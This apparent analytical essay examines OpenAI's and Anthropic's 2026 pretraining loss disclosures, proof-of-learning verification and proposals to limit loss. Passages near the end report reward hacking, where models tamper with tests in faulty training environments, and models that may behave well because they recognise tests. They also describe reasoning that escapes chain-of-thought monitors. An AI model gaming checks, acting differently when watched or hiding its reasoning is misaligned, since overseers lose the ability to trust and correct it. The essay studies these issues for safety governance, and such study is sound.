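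A worse problem is that different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated stretch of training never matches exactly and the verifier has to allow some error. Other researchers soon showed how to forge records that stayed within this allowance, using less computation than honest training. In 2023 Jia and several of the original team published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

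Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit (the OpenAI employee who later answered Davidmanheim) and David Duvenaud proposed a stronger version the same year. It makes the developer commit in advance to the random number that determines the order of the data. It also checks for the slight, temporary improvement a model shows on text it has just seen, which is missing if the developer trained on something other than the claimed text. In experiments on small models, including GPT-2, the method caught all the attacks then known. A small amount of undeclared extra data could still get through, and the verifier needs the checkpoints and the data.

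None of this reveals a run that the developer never mentions. Shavit addressed that problem in another 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains each fingerprint. A large secret run would leave fingerprints that the developer's records could not explain. This is the only remedy here that could show a lab's list of runs is complete, but it requires changes to the chips' software and a reliable register of who owns the chips. The proposal was a research plan, and much of the engineering had yet to be done.

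In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh found a way to repeat training exactly on different types of chip, by recording how the original run rounded its numbers. This removes the need for the margin of error that forgers had exploited. The largest language model they tested had 117 million weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret, so they could remove the need to show anyone the weights. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system for proving training this way in 2024, and it took 15 minutes to prove one step for a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run with as many steps as Amber's would take nearly eight years, even for a model hundreds of times smaller than Amber.

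Proving a loss figure is much easier, because the developer needs to show only that weights with a certain hash produce a certain loss on a certain text, not how the weights were trained. Also in 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues proved the output of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one graphics chip would need about 30 hours for Model A's 250,000 tokens in the earlier example. A frontier model is far larger, but the work can easily be divided among many chips.

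Such a proof would let the public check a loss without trusting the lab or an evaluator. Post-training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so someone would also have to verify the record of post-training to connect the proof to the product customers use.

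## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published losses in late 2026 that readers cannot verify. Outsiders still began analysing them within days, so the two releases are the best test so far of whether the public can learn anything useful from published losses. They test only part of the proposal, because each company gave one final loss per model, with no loss curves from during training and no checkpoint evaluations.

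### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chart starts with GPT-3.5, from 2022, and ends with an internal model that the company had not released as of 22 November 2026. The losses are for base models, meaning models at the end of pretraining. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code.

The table combines figures from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report; oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese one; and 机器之心. The last column gives each finished model's score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

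| Model | Year | Loss of the base model | AECI of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.913 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | – |

In 2024 and 2025, lower loss no longer reliably meant higher ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which have almost equal losses although o3 scores 22 points higher, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a clearly lower score.

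The chart also shows how little OpenAI's base models improved for most of this period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better on this measure. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a larger model. He dates the recovery to GPT-5.3 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

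Pachocki published the figures because he wants developers to use perplexity to compare themselves and to inform shared safety standards, including common limits on how far loss may fall. He concedes that competitors can now see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify that.

He also matched losses to abilities after the fact, using one company's models. According to 自由時報, he wrote that important new skills in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once loss fell below 0.8, and that breakthroughs on open mathematical problems began at about 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he can't say what they will be, and existing tests may not cover them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

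According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki's post notes that letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its perplexity. The chart therefore can't show the main improvement of the o1 and o3 generation.

### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". His chart runs from Claude 1, released in March 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 and Claude 3 Opus 0.295. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, although their AECI scores rose from 130 to about 140. Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 both had a loss of 0.250, and Fable 5.2 had 0.237. The unreleased models had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, and Kaplan confirmed that the last is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally.

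机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Dividing each fall by the time it took gives a milder picture:

| Period | Models | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 – April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| April – November 2026 | Mythos Preview to the November internal model | 0.025 | 0.043 |

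The pace of decline after April 2026 was less than twice that of the previous 14 months, though a 14-month average can't show whether most of the earlier fall came at the end, with Mythos Preview itself. The dates in the last row also aren't equivalent, because the row starts with a public announcement and ends with an unreleased model. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, lowers the last figure from 0.043 to about 0.034 a year.

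The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, but its AECI score was 3.6 points lower, presumably because of differences in post-training. The November internal model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

### How people reacted to the publication

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR was glad OpenAI had released the figures and hoped other companies would follow. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, said OpenAI had recently published an incredible amount of valuable data. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

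Kokotajlo had grounds for the comparison. On 5 November, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic had given it unusually deep access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also proposed three public measures, none of which was loss: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

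On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to publish their losses, even if readers couldn't at first compare them across companies. Anthropic published its losses four days later, and 机器之心 reports that people then began asking Google to do the same. A lab's willingness to publish evidently depends partly on whether a rival has gone first, since Anthropic went from redacting most of METR's best evidence to publishing its loss record in a month. However, nobody outside the company has confirmed that the redacted evidence included losses.

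### METR's analysis of the OpenAI figures

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, published an analysis two days after OpenAI's release. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines, one for each side of a break in February 2026:

before the break: loss = L₀ − 0.022 × (t − t₀)

after the break: loss = L₀ − 0.156 × (t − t₀)

Here t is the date in years, t₀ is the date of the break and L₀ is the loss at that date. The second line falls 7.1 times as steeply as the first. The ratio is uncertain because only a few models came out after February 2026. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Cotra and Denain left the internal model out of the fit. Including it would probably have made the second line steeper, because its loss is the lowest on the chart.

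The slower line, at 0.022 a year, roughly summarizes an uneven period. Loss fell by 0.073 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which is more than three years of decline at that rate. It then stayed nearly flat until 2026, apart from GPT-4.5. OpenAI's record therefore looks more like a drop, a plateau and another drop than a slow decline that suddenly sped up.

The internal model's loss would need to fall by 0.032 to reach 0.70, the top of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, and by 0.052 to reach 0.68. The middle row of the table uses the average pace from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, a period that includes both the plateau and the later drop.

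| Assumed pace | Fall per year | Time from 0.732 to 0.70 | Time from 0.732 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.041 | 9 months | 15 months |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

OpenAI would reach 0.70 around February 2027 at the new pace and in spring 2028 at the old one. Given METR's uncertainty about the ratio, the faster forecast ranges from just under two months to a little over four. The date depends much more on whether the new pace lasts, which depends on what caused it.

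### Why benchmarks didn't show the same break

Benchmark scores had begun rising faster two years earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started rising 90% faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster that October. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from Epoch AI, tested several kinds of trend against four measures of ability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed none.

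Model ability accelerated in 2024 while OpenAI's losses hardly moved. In 2026, losses fell several times faster, but ECI didn't speed up to match. An outsider would have needed both the losses and the benchmark results to see both changes.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, that even the benchmark trend combines two separate events. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic's change came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, though many people attribute the change to AI agents helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, loss figures alone couldn't have revealed either event.

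METR researchers proposed a reason for the 2026 mismatch between loss and benchmark scores in a short note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures each prediction separately, while most hard benchmarks let a model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If the new base models are much better at single predictions but gain less than older ones from long reasoning, loss would drop sharply while benchmark scores would rise at their usual rate. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

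A lab could test the idea by giving its old and new models the same problems twice, once making them answer immediately and once letting them reason at length first. If the idea is right, the new models' lead should be larger when both sets of models answer immediately. Publishing those scores would reveal little about how the lab trained its models.

### Rival explanations of the acceleration

The most alarming explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI released four days before it published its losses, measures how coding agents are accelerating the company's research and where their performance is still uneven. According to 自由時報, Pachocki said that OpenAI's gains in 2026 came mainly from long-running research and more compute, and that automation contributed a smaller part. But he warns that AI could conceivably produce a burst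 of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. It was widely known, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then came a model called Spud in about March 2026, right around METR's break. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having solved its problems, OpenAI could apply everything it had learned in the meantime and use computing capacity that had grown while its models had not.

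gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra shares its pretraining with the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which would put it five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for one more big run, or several that overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report.

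Anthropic's record gives gw's account some support. The two companies' losses aren't comparable, but dividing each company's new pace by its old one cancels the units. The ratio is about 7 for OpenAI and only about 2 for Anthropic, even with the unreleased models included. Both companies use AI heavily in their research, so if that were the main cause of the faster pace, the ratios should be closer. A two-year backlog at OpenAI would affect only OpenAI's ratio. The comparison isn't conclusive, because loss becomes harder to reduce as it nears the floor for a given text, and Anthropic's loss may be nearer its floor.

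A rough calculation also suggests that OpenAI wouldn't have needed anything extraordinary. With the constants that Epoch AI recovered from DeepMind's chart, and a good balance between model size and text, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks with compute C as follows:

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−0.178)

Ten times the compute therefore removes about a third of the avoidable loss. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the loss on its code is unavoidable, so the table uses three possible values. The last column gives the increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra compute, needed to get from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

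| Assumed unavoidable loss | Avoidable loss, GPT-4.5 | Avoidable loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.461 | 3.5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.376 | 0.261 | 8 times |
| 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.111 | 54 times |

A larger run and a backlog of improvements would easily explain an eightfold increase in 21 months, but a 54-fold increase would be much harder to explain that way. These multiples are only a guide, because the constants come from models trained on ordinary text in 2022, but they show how much the interpretation depends on a number OpenAI hasn't published.

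Another possibility is that the training text contained more code, which would make results on a chart based on code look better than they are. Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's chart. Ivanov concludes from 19 open-weight models that the amount of code doesn't matter much, but those models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and don't include OpenAI's closed ones. They show that loss on code is usually a fair stand-in for loss in general, but can't show that this remained true when OpenAI changed its training recipe.

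Changing the training text can also produce a real improvement. In the small-scale experiments Patel and Han (2026) ran for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, better data saved more compute than better models did. If OpenAI's new text made its models better at everything, the chart is accurate, but outsiders can't see the text that produced the improvement.

Mowshowitz doubts Ord's other suspicion, that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The small size of the held-out sample is unlikely to explain the shape on its own. If the sample contained only 200 files, and the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra varied between files with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the average improvement would be about 0.007, far smaller than the actual improvement of 0.115.

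A bias towards newer models is a more serious worry. To explain the whole gap, leaked test code that Astra had memorised would have to account for about 13% of GPT-4.5's total penalty, which would be a lot for a sample OpenAI says it held out. Near-copies of test code, and test code written by OpenAI's own models, are harder to rule out.

### What would settle the question

Cotra and Denain's post also discusses what other data would help interpret the break. The obvious candidate is the compute used for each model, which Raschka had asked for on the day of OpenAI's release. If compute jumped in 2026 and loss fell about as much as a scaling law predicts, delayed scaling would be enough to explain the break. If compute grew steadily, the gain must have come from better methods, better data or a flaw in the measurement.

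Training loss curves would show the same distinction more directly. Suppose OpenAI published the curves for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra against compute, with their learning-rate schedules. If the curves overlapped and Astra's continued further, the improvement came from scale. If Astra's loss was well below GPT-4.5's at the same compute, OpenAI had learned to train more efficiently.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Record that would test it |
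|---|---|---|
| AI-accelerated research | Less compute needed for a given loss, with the saving growing faster over time | Compute per model, and a history of who or what found each improvement |
| Delayed scaling | A jump in compute and methods in 2026, then a slower pace | Compute per model, within-run curves and a list of abandoned runs |
| More code in training | Loss on code falling much faster than loss on prose | Loss on several kinds of text, and the share of code in training |
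| Measurement artefact | A smaller break, or none, on a different text | Loss on fresh text, in bits per byte |

Losses on prose and on fresh text would be the easiest of these records to produce, since OpenAI presumably still has the models. These losses would also reveal less to competitors than compute figures would.

No record of training can separate AI-accelerated research from a backlog of human research, because both would appear as better methods. Pachocki adds a complication in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*. He believes that progress in methods tends to follow access to compute, so a lab that gets more chips will usually improve its methods too. Finding out how much AI contributed would require examining how the lab's researchers came up with each improvement. METR attempted that kind of inquiry at Anthropic and, even with deep access, found that much of the evidence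 it saw had several plausible interpretations.

### What outsiders learned

Some of the news was already public. Pachocki had written in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining was making OpenAI's models much smarter even without written reasoning, and gw could list public clues to both the plateau and the recovery. But outsiders could not measure the change from these descriptions. Within days of OpenAI publishing numbers, METR estimated the size of the break, gw disputed its cause, and Ord questioned the measurement. Mowshowitz became more confident that AI progress was accelerating.

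The figures would have been more useful earlier. Raschka welcomed them as rare evidence from a closed lab that pretraining isn't reaching a plateau. If OpenAI had published the same chart at the end of 2025, it would have suggested nearly the opposite, since it would have shown GPT-5.2 barely ahead of GPT-4. People deciding at the time whether safety rules should focus on pretraining or reinforcement learning would have benefited from knowing that almost all of OpenAI's progress was coming from reinforcement learning.

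The records covered unreleased models, which public benchmarks couldn't because nobody outside the companies can normally test those models. OpenAI had a base model about two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the new pace. In August, Anthropic had an internal model that nearly matched the loss of Fable 5.2, which it released later. A regulator or company that judged the frontier only by the models on sale would have had an outdated view of it.

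On the same day as Kaplan's post, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many of them far fewer, according to 机器之心. He gave an upper bound for the group rather than a figure for each model, so the disclosure can't be matched to the points on the loss chart. It still showed a weakness in existing law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model.

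## Whether published losses could support common limits on development

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses mainly to help rival labs agree on when to slow down. Davidmanheim quotes his proposal that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No lab would go past a limit until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Mowshowitz quotes Altman supporting the idea and linking it to the White House Accord, in which AI companies voluntarily committed to develop safety standards.

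The argument for a limit on loss depends on four claims:

- New abilities come mainly from lower loss.
- Labs can measure loss in a way that allows comparison.
- Labs would keep to the limit.
- The delay would give safety researchers useful time.

### Why loss is an attractive limit

Loss has some advantages over test scores. According to 机器之心, Pachocki says that it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling the way benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Benchmark ceilings are a growing problem. Two days before OpenAI's release, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

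A lab can also measure loss before it starts reinforcement learning. In principle, it could track the loss during pretraining and stop at the limit, but an outsider could check this only with a curve of the loss during the run. OpenAI and Anthropic have published records with one final loss per model, which would let an outsider detect a breach only after it had happened.

The claim that labs can be compared is the easiest of the four to defend. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could easily build a shared test, and measuring loss in bits per byte would account for differences between tokenizers. The harder problem is that a single limit would affect labs differently. Suppose no lab may go below 0.29 bits per byte, the leading lab is at 0.30 and its rival is at 0.33. The leader would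 have to stop almost immediately while the rival caught up. Setting each lab's limit relative to its own latest model would avoid this and wouldn't need a shared test, but it would lock in the current ranking, which the rival would presumably reject.

### Abilities that improve while loss stays the same

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but objects to using it as a limit, first because it does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 (0.876) and allowed o3 (0.902), although o3 scored 12 points higher on AECI.

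By 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models that shared a loss of 0.279 also gained 10.5 AECI points in about eight months, or roughly 16 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the whole frontier gains 16.6 points a year on its own version of the index. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but a loss limit of 0.279 seems unlikely to have slowed Anthropic much during those eight months. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on ability and no upper bound.

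Pachocki wrote only that progress in pretraining is the main way *surprising* new abilities emerge, which is a narrower claim than saying that loss measures ability. Reinforcement learning might mostly bring out skills that pretraining has already made possible, in which case a limit on loss would eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning too. A lab could test this by applying its current post-training to an old base model, such as GPT-4o's, and publishing the scores. If the old model scored close to current frontier models, the case for limiting loss would be very weak.

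Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further progress depends on better pretraining. They think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable AI despite the limit.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow things down, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. He measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' training data ended, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted a straight-line formula:

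ECI = k − m × loss + 6.9 × t

Here t is the finished model's release date in years, and k and m are constants. The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. Its last term shows that, among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rise by 6.9 points for each later year of release (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

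If that holds for closed labs, a limit on loss could at most cut the pace of progress by about half. A year's worth of improvements would then take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months across the interval. Ivanov points out that halving the pace is still better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount.

He isn't sure that the result transfers, and it could be wrong in either direction. Under a limit, labs would move researchers and computing power into post-training, so models at a fixed loss would probably improve faster than they do now, which is why he says "at most". But open developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, and a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so some of the improvement that Ivanov measured may not be available to it.

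It is also unclear what "half" means. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of extra ability as a rise from 85 to 100. Similarly, half as many points a year on the Epoch index might mean much more or much less than half the added danger.

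### How a lab could make its loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people make it a target. Under a limit, a lab would want its loss to look high, and 机器之心 gives several of the methods he lists for this. A lab could raise its reported loss without necessarily weakening the finished model by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, switching to a design that doesn't predict tokens in order, or measuring the loss on text whose format doesn't match the training data.

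Cheating could be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. For example, a lab could declare pretraining finished just before the final fall in the learning rate, report the higher loss at that point, and call the rest of the schedule post-training. Kaplan also expects labs under a limit might move some ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

A lab could also disguise its progress more crudely, by replacing each of the model's predicted probabilities p with a blend of 95% of p and 5% of a uniform guess over all the tokens. The ranking of the possible next tokens would stay the same, so the model's best guess would never change, but the loss would rise by about −ln 0.95, or 0.051. That small change would be enough to make a model with a true loss of 0.68, at the bottom of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities, appear to have a loss of 0.73, about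 the same as OpenAI's current internal model.

An auditor with access to the model could undo that blend in minutes. Larsen and colleagues give another deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out anything the lab had hidden. They worry more about cases where nobody can say whether a change counts as gaming. For example, a lab might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because that works better, and accidentally raise its reported loss.

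People disagree about whether pretraining loss is easier to game than the alternatives. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Kaplan disagrees because customers don't buy pretraining loss, so a lab can make it look worse without losing sales. To get a worse score on a broad index of finished models, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it has, and auditors would find a lie easier to catch.

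Kaplan's point about customers is convincing for models on sale but much weaker for internal models, which matter most to a limit meant to stop AI from speeding up AI research. A lab could test an internal model with poor prompts, report a low score, and still use the model's full capabilities.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

A limit on pretraining alone could also make AI more dangerous. Kaplan expects that labs would train smaller base models and then apply much more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on simulated tasks with automatic scoring, called environments. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it. For example, a coding environment that checks only whether the tests pass may reward a model for tampering with them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of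 these environments, and that evidence suggests faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's new evidence comes from an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Four Claude models that went through post-training at around the same time scored as follows, according to 机器之心:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
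| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan attributes this to smarter base models generalising better from their alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, noting that Fable 5.2 also scored highest for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it could tell it was being tested.

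The four scores compare weaker and stronger base models. They also don't show what happens when a lab applies more and more reinforcement learning to the same base model, which is part of Kaplan's objection. Testing that would require repeating the same audit on checkpoints taken at regular points during reinforcement learning. Anthropic could publish the results without releasing any weights, and they would be more relevant to this dispute than the loss record.

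OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, a model can do more without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read this reasoning see less of what the model is doing. Kaplan accepts much of this. According to 机器之心, he acknowledged that OpenAI found models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell, and that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Guan and colleagues had earlier found that a smaller model reasoning at length is easier to monitor than a larger one reasoning briefly, which also supports OpenAI's view.

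Kaplan replies that better pretraining will improve the monitors too, and that limiting only pretraining is riskier overall. His first point is not very reassuring, because a smarter monitor can detect subtler signs in a model's written reasoning but can't read a step the model never wrote down. It would have to judge the model by its actions or use tools that inspect its internals. The dispute is about which danger grows faster: bad habits learned in reinforcement learning, or reasoning that monitors can't see. Neither company has published evidence that settles it.

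### What the delay would achieve

Even if labs obeyed a limit, they could build up a stock of unused discoveries. Lorica notes Anthropic's point that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this stock an "overhang". Thieves could steal it, or a lab that broke the agreement could use it to quickly reach the level it would have reached without the limit. Larsen and colleagues add that nearly every way of slowing AI has a similar problem, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. A limit on loss creates a smaller overhang than a limit on overall ability would, because labs can continue post-training.

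The limit might not gain much time. At Ivanov's central estimate, a year under the limit would put AI about six months behind where it would otherwise have been, before any catching up. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

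The milestone is the vaguest part of the proposal. "A successor" to monitoring written reasoning isn't a test that a lab can pass or fail, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether it had been met. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Without a clear milestone, labs would probably either drop the limit under commercial pressure or argue about it indefinitely. There is also little time to draft one, because at METR's estimate of the new pace, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 around February 2027.

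Larsen and colleagues still support a simple version, in which labs agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think labs could start with an imperfect standard and fix loopholes as they find them. This makes sense if the first agreement leads to better ones. But a limit on loss could do harm if labs and governments treated it as the whole solution, because stronger measures might then seem unnecessary.

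### Loss compared with compute

Most existing rules for frontier AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these rules assume greater ability comes from larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length. The warning also applies to a limit on pretraining loss.

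Loss has one clear advantage over compute in that it reflects better pretraining methods as well as bigger runs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, so a fixed compute limit would become 36 times looser. A fixed loss limit doesn't loosen when pretraining becomes more efficient, although it does when post-training improves.

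This seems to have happened already, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without slowing its internal research or exceeding that figure in any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because labs need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

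One advantage of compute over loss is that it's harder to fake. It takes physical chips and electricity, which outsiders can partly track, whereas only someone with access to the base model can measure its loss. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, try to keep that advantage by limiting how a company divides its compute instead of how much it uses in one run. In their example, the share used for research into new capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Companies would log every job in GPU-hours, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think strong audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

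A limit like this would slow both the search for better methods and the training runs that use them, so fewer unused discoveries would accumulate. It would also cover reinforcement learning. But companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would therefore count doubtful cases as capabilities research, accepting that this would sometimes restrict harmless projects.

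### Kaplan's counter-proposal

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the labs would check the figures for unreleased models.

These measures cover much of what loss misses, but they have their own weaknesses. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index uses hundreds of benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the index, describes most of them as internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores. A companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that different reasonable choices of benchmark can make a model look stronger or weaker. It adds that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. Anthropic has since trained stronger models, so this problem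 has probably got worse.

The acceleration of AI research is even harder to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If labs had agreed to stay below twice the earlier pace, METR couldn't have said whether Anthropic was complying. Readers couldn't have judged compliance themselves either, because METR had to leave out most of its best evidence.

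Kaplan links these measures to a waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A lab that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period doesn't depend on an exact threshold for loss or ability, so it is more robust than a limit on either. It still requires some measure of which models count as frontier models.

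### Publishing losses without limiting them

Most of the objections to a limit don't apply to publication. Kaplan rejected loss as the sole basis for a limit in the same post in which he published Anthropic's losses. Reinforcement learning makes loss a bad measure of a finished model's ability. Readers of published losses can correct for that by also looking at test scores, but a rule that stops training at a fixed loss leaves no room for that correction.

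But a limit would make the published figures less trustworthy, because it would give labs a reason to overstate their loss, which is much easier than understating it. Labs may already have a weak incentive to do this, since Pachocki proposed the limit in the same post as OpenAI's figures, and every lab that publishes its losses now knows how others might use them. There is no sign that Anthropic adjusted its losses in response.

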